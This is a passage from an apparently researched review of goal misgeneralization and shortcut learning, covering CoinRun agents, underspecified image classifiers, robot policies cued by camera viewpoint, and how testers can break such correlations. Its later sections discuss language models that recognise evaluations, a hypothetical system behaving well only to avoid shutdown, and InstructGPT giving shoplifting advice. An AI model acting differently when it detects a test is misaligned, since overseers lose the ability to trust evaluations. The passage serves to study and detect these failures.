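The share of coins collected is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies.

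Another useful control is to make the coin invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) found that an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it must have collected most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable to test whether the agent had learned "go right" or "go to the end wall". The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right". But its second output, an estimate of future reward, was highest just before the wall, and adding or removing the coin did not measurably change the estimate. The network had therefore learned different cues for its two outputs. Attribution maps for the estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered too.

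Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system, in a new setting, is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal instead. "Capable" means that a little further training or a suitable prompt would be enough for the system to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. It excludes systems that simply stop working, such as an agent that gets stuck when its view is turned upside down.

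Shah and colleagues list Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model as an example of misgeneralization, with "detect hospital" as its unintended goal. The example fits only loosely, because the model still did much better than chance at Indiana and so had probably learned some signs of pneumonia as well. Many models with location-bound shortcuts similarly combine the shortcut with some of the intended signal.

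### Two rules that agree on every test image

A classifier that detects an animal and one that detects the clearing where it was photographed get the same score if they agree on every test image. Developers can't distinguish the two by adding more similar pictures.

A few exceptions hardly help. If two classifiers disagree on a share *d* of the test images, then

|accuracy₁ − accuracy₂| ≤ *d*.

If 2 of 2,000 pictures show a deer outside the clearing, a classifier that detects deer and one that detects the clearing can differ in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1 point for an accuracy of 95% on 2,000 independent images. But on the two exceptions, the deer classifier is always right and the clearing classifier is always wrong. Developers therefore need to find or create many pictures on which the two rules disagree, and report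 those results separately.

The same arithmetic affects training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that follows the wrong goal can do badly there. When such levels are rare, following the wrong goal loses the agent little reward, so training may never correct it. In two of the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly improved the result (Langosco et al.). The share of such levels needed evidently depends on the task.

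Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, this worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished reaching the cheese from going to the corner. In the most complex game, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly. If no available level separates the goals, the method must be able to edit levels to create one.

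Armstrong and colleagues describe software that compares training levels with new, unlabelled ones and produces two candidate goals that both fit the training rewards. A person then looks at an example of each and picks the right one. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The method is proprietary and comes from Armstrong's company, and CoinRun is an easy case because a person can see the difference between the two goals in two pictures.

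### Equal scores from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, show that models can differ in this way even when developers train them identically. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good internal scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

In one experiment, 50 image classifiers differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

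"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports that the AUCs of 10 models that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on a camera type left out of training than on the standard test set. There were fewer images from the new camera type, but that could not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four known camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

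A hospital that retrains a model needs to repeat the tests, even if the data and the internal score stay the same. Developers can also train several copies and look for new images on which they disagree, without having to name a cue. But agreement is weak reassurance, because all the copies may learn the same shortcut. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization in agents trained from different random starting points.

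Shortcuts can arise from underspecification, but also when a misleading cue improves the internal score. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these two causes, and the pooled hospital data in Zech and colleagues' study is an example of the second.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a close parallel to pooled hospital data in generalist robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many are trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. Each project tends to have its own room, camera positions and tasks, so the background and viewpoint can reveal the project and therefore the likely task.

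In a simulation, Xing and colleagues told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different project's data. This shows that the policies were not following the instruction, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show which visual cue they used.

A smaller experiment with a real robot arm isolated the effect of viewpoint. The researchers took π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they then gave it the instruction for one task with the camera position of the other, it often did the task that matched the camera. The table shows people's scores for how strongly the robot followed the viewpoint, with 0 meaning not at all.

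| Further training data | Shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked because it paired one viewpoint with more than one instruction, so the robot could no longer rely on the viewpoint alone. Some of the higher success rate may come from the extra demonstrations, but the generated images also reduced the shortcut without adding any. In another real-robot experiment, swapping objects between the two sets of images lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

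Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly viewpoint and task are linked when two projects share neither. If the two vary independently within each project, the strength of the link is

4 / (*C* + 4),

where 1 means that the viewpoint fully determines the task. *C* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two projects, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per project, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each project, every one of the four lists contributes 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the link is 0.33. The viewpoint then reveals only which project's four tasks are possible.

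More variety in training does harm if it is arranged badly. In a simulation, one policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10 but each task had its own viewpoint.

### Applying the tests elsewhere

The most useful method to carry over is to break the suspected correlation on purpose, as the tests with the moved coin and the swapped viewpoints did. Two tasks and two viewpoints make four combinations. If training covers two of them, the test should cover the other two, with the original two as a control. The tester also has to check whether the system does the task the cue suggests or simply fails.

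Many independent test environments are still necessary, but they have to differ in ways that separate the intended behavior from the shortcut. The 100,000 CoinRun levels had different obstacles but only one rule for placing the coin, so they were equivalent to a single environment for separating "get the coin" from "go right". Similarly, a thousand conversations written from one template may provide little evidence of how a chatbot behaves outside that template.

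Testers should also try any new detection method on systems with a known fault, as researchers did with planted shortcuts in images. In CoinRun, they could use one agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level and another trained with the coin in random places. A good method should flag the first agent and clear the second. Testing only the first would not expose a method that flags every agent.

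### Models that can recognise a test

The comparison with image classifiers is weaker for systems that can recognise a test. An image with a pasted deer may differ from a classifier's training images, but its training did not reward it for behaving differently during an audit. A language model might follow the rule "behave well when this looks like a test". On every test the model recognises, that rule produces the same behaviour as "behave well", so adding more tests it recognises cannot distinguish the two rules. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that behaves well in training only because it would otherwise be shut down, and note that it would behave identically to the intended system there.

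Current language models can often recognise a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use to 12 models, and asked whether each record came from a test. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

This benchmark had a source shortcut of its own. Among the records of real use, the identity of the AI model that wrote each record explained 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. About 44% of these records involved an AI agent working with tools, mostly on code, compared with 24% of the evaluations, so some of the models' success may come from recognising the type of task. Li and colleagues measured only what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on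 the answer.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unprompted signs that six models with public weights had recognised a test. A probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no such sign, and the probe's score for a prompt was only weakly correlated with whether the answer mentioned being tested (below 0.19 in every case). Finding information inside a model therefore does not show that the model uses it, and the same applies to information about hospitals and scanners in imaging models.

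The researchers then changed the models' internal features along the direction the probe had found. This raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. The direction can affect what a model writes, although such a large artificial change doesn't show what happens in normal use. Li and colleagues cite other studies in which similar changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. Changing internal features is the nearest equivalent to editing an image's background, but it requires access to the model's weights.

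Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

### Goals that are harder to edit

An agent can also create new conditions by acting, whereas an image classifier does not change the scenes it classifies. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a game where they collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained in games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. Agents trained in games of 100 steps did not have this problem. A test that is shorter than real use could miss such a failure.

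A developer can outline the deer in a camera-trap picture and replace everything outside it, but a tester can't separate a goal like "be helpful" from its context this way. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's meetings with friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user prefers" might have led to the same action on every request until the pandemic began. To tell them apart earlier, a tester would have had to imagine a world in which people avoid restaurants. Many other conditions never vary in the training data, and nobody can list them all.

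It may also be unclear which rule the developers rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned to give informative answers regardless of harm because most of its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so the model may have learned exactly the rule they rewarded.
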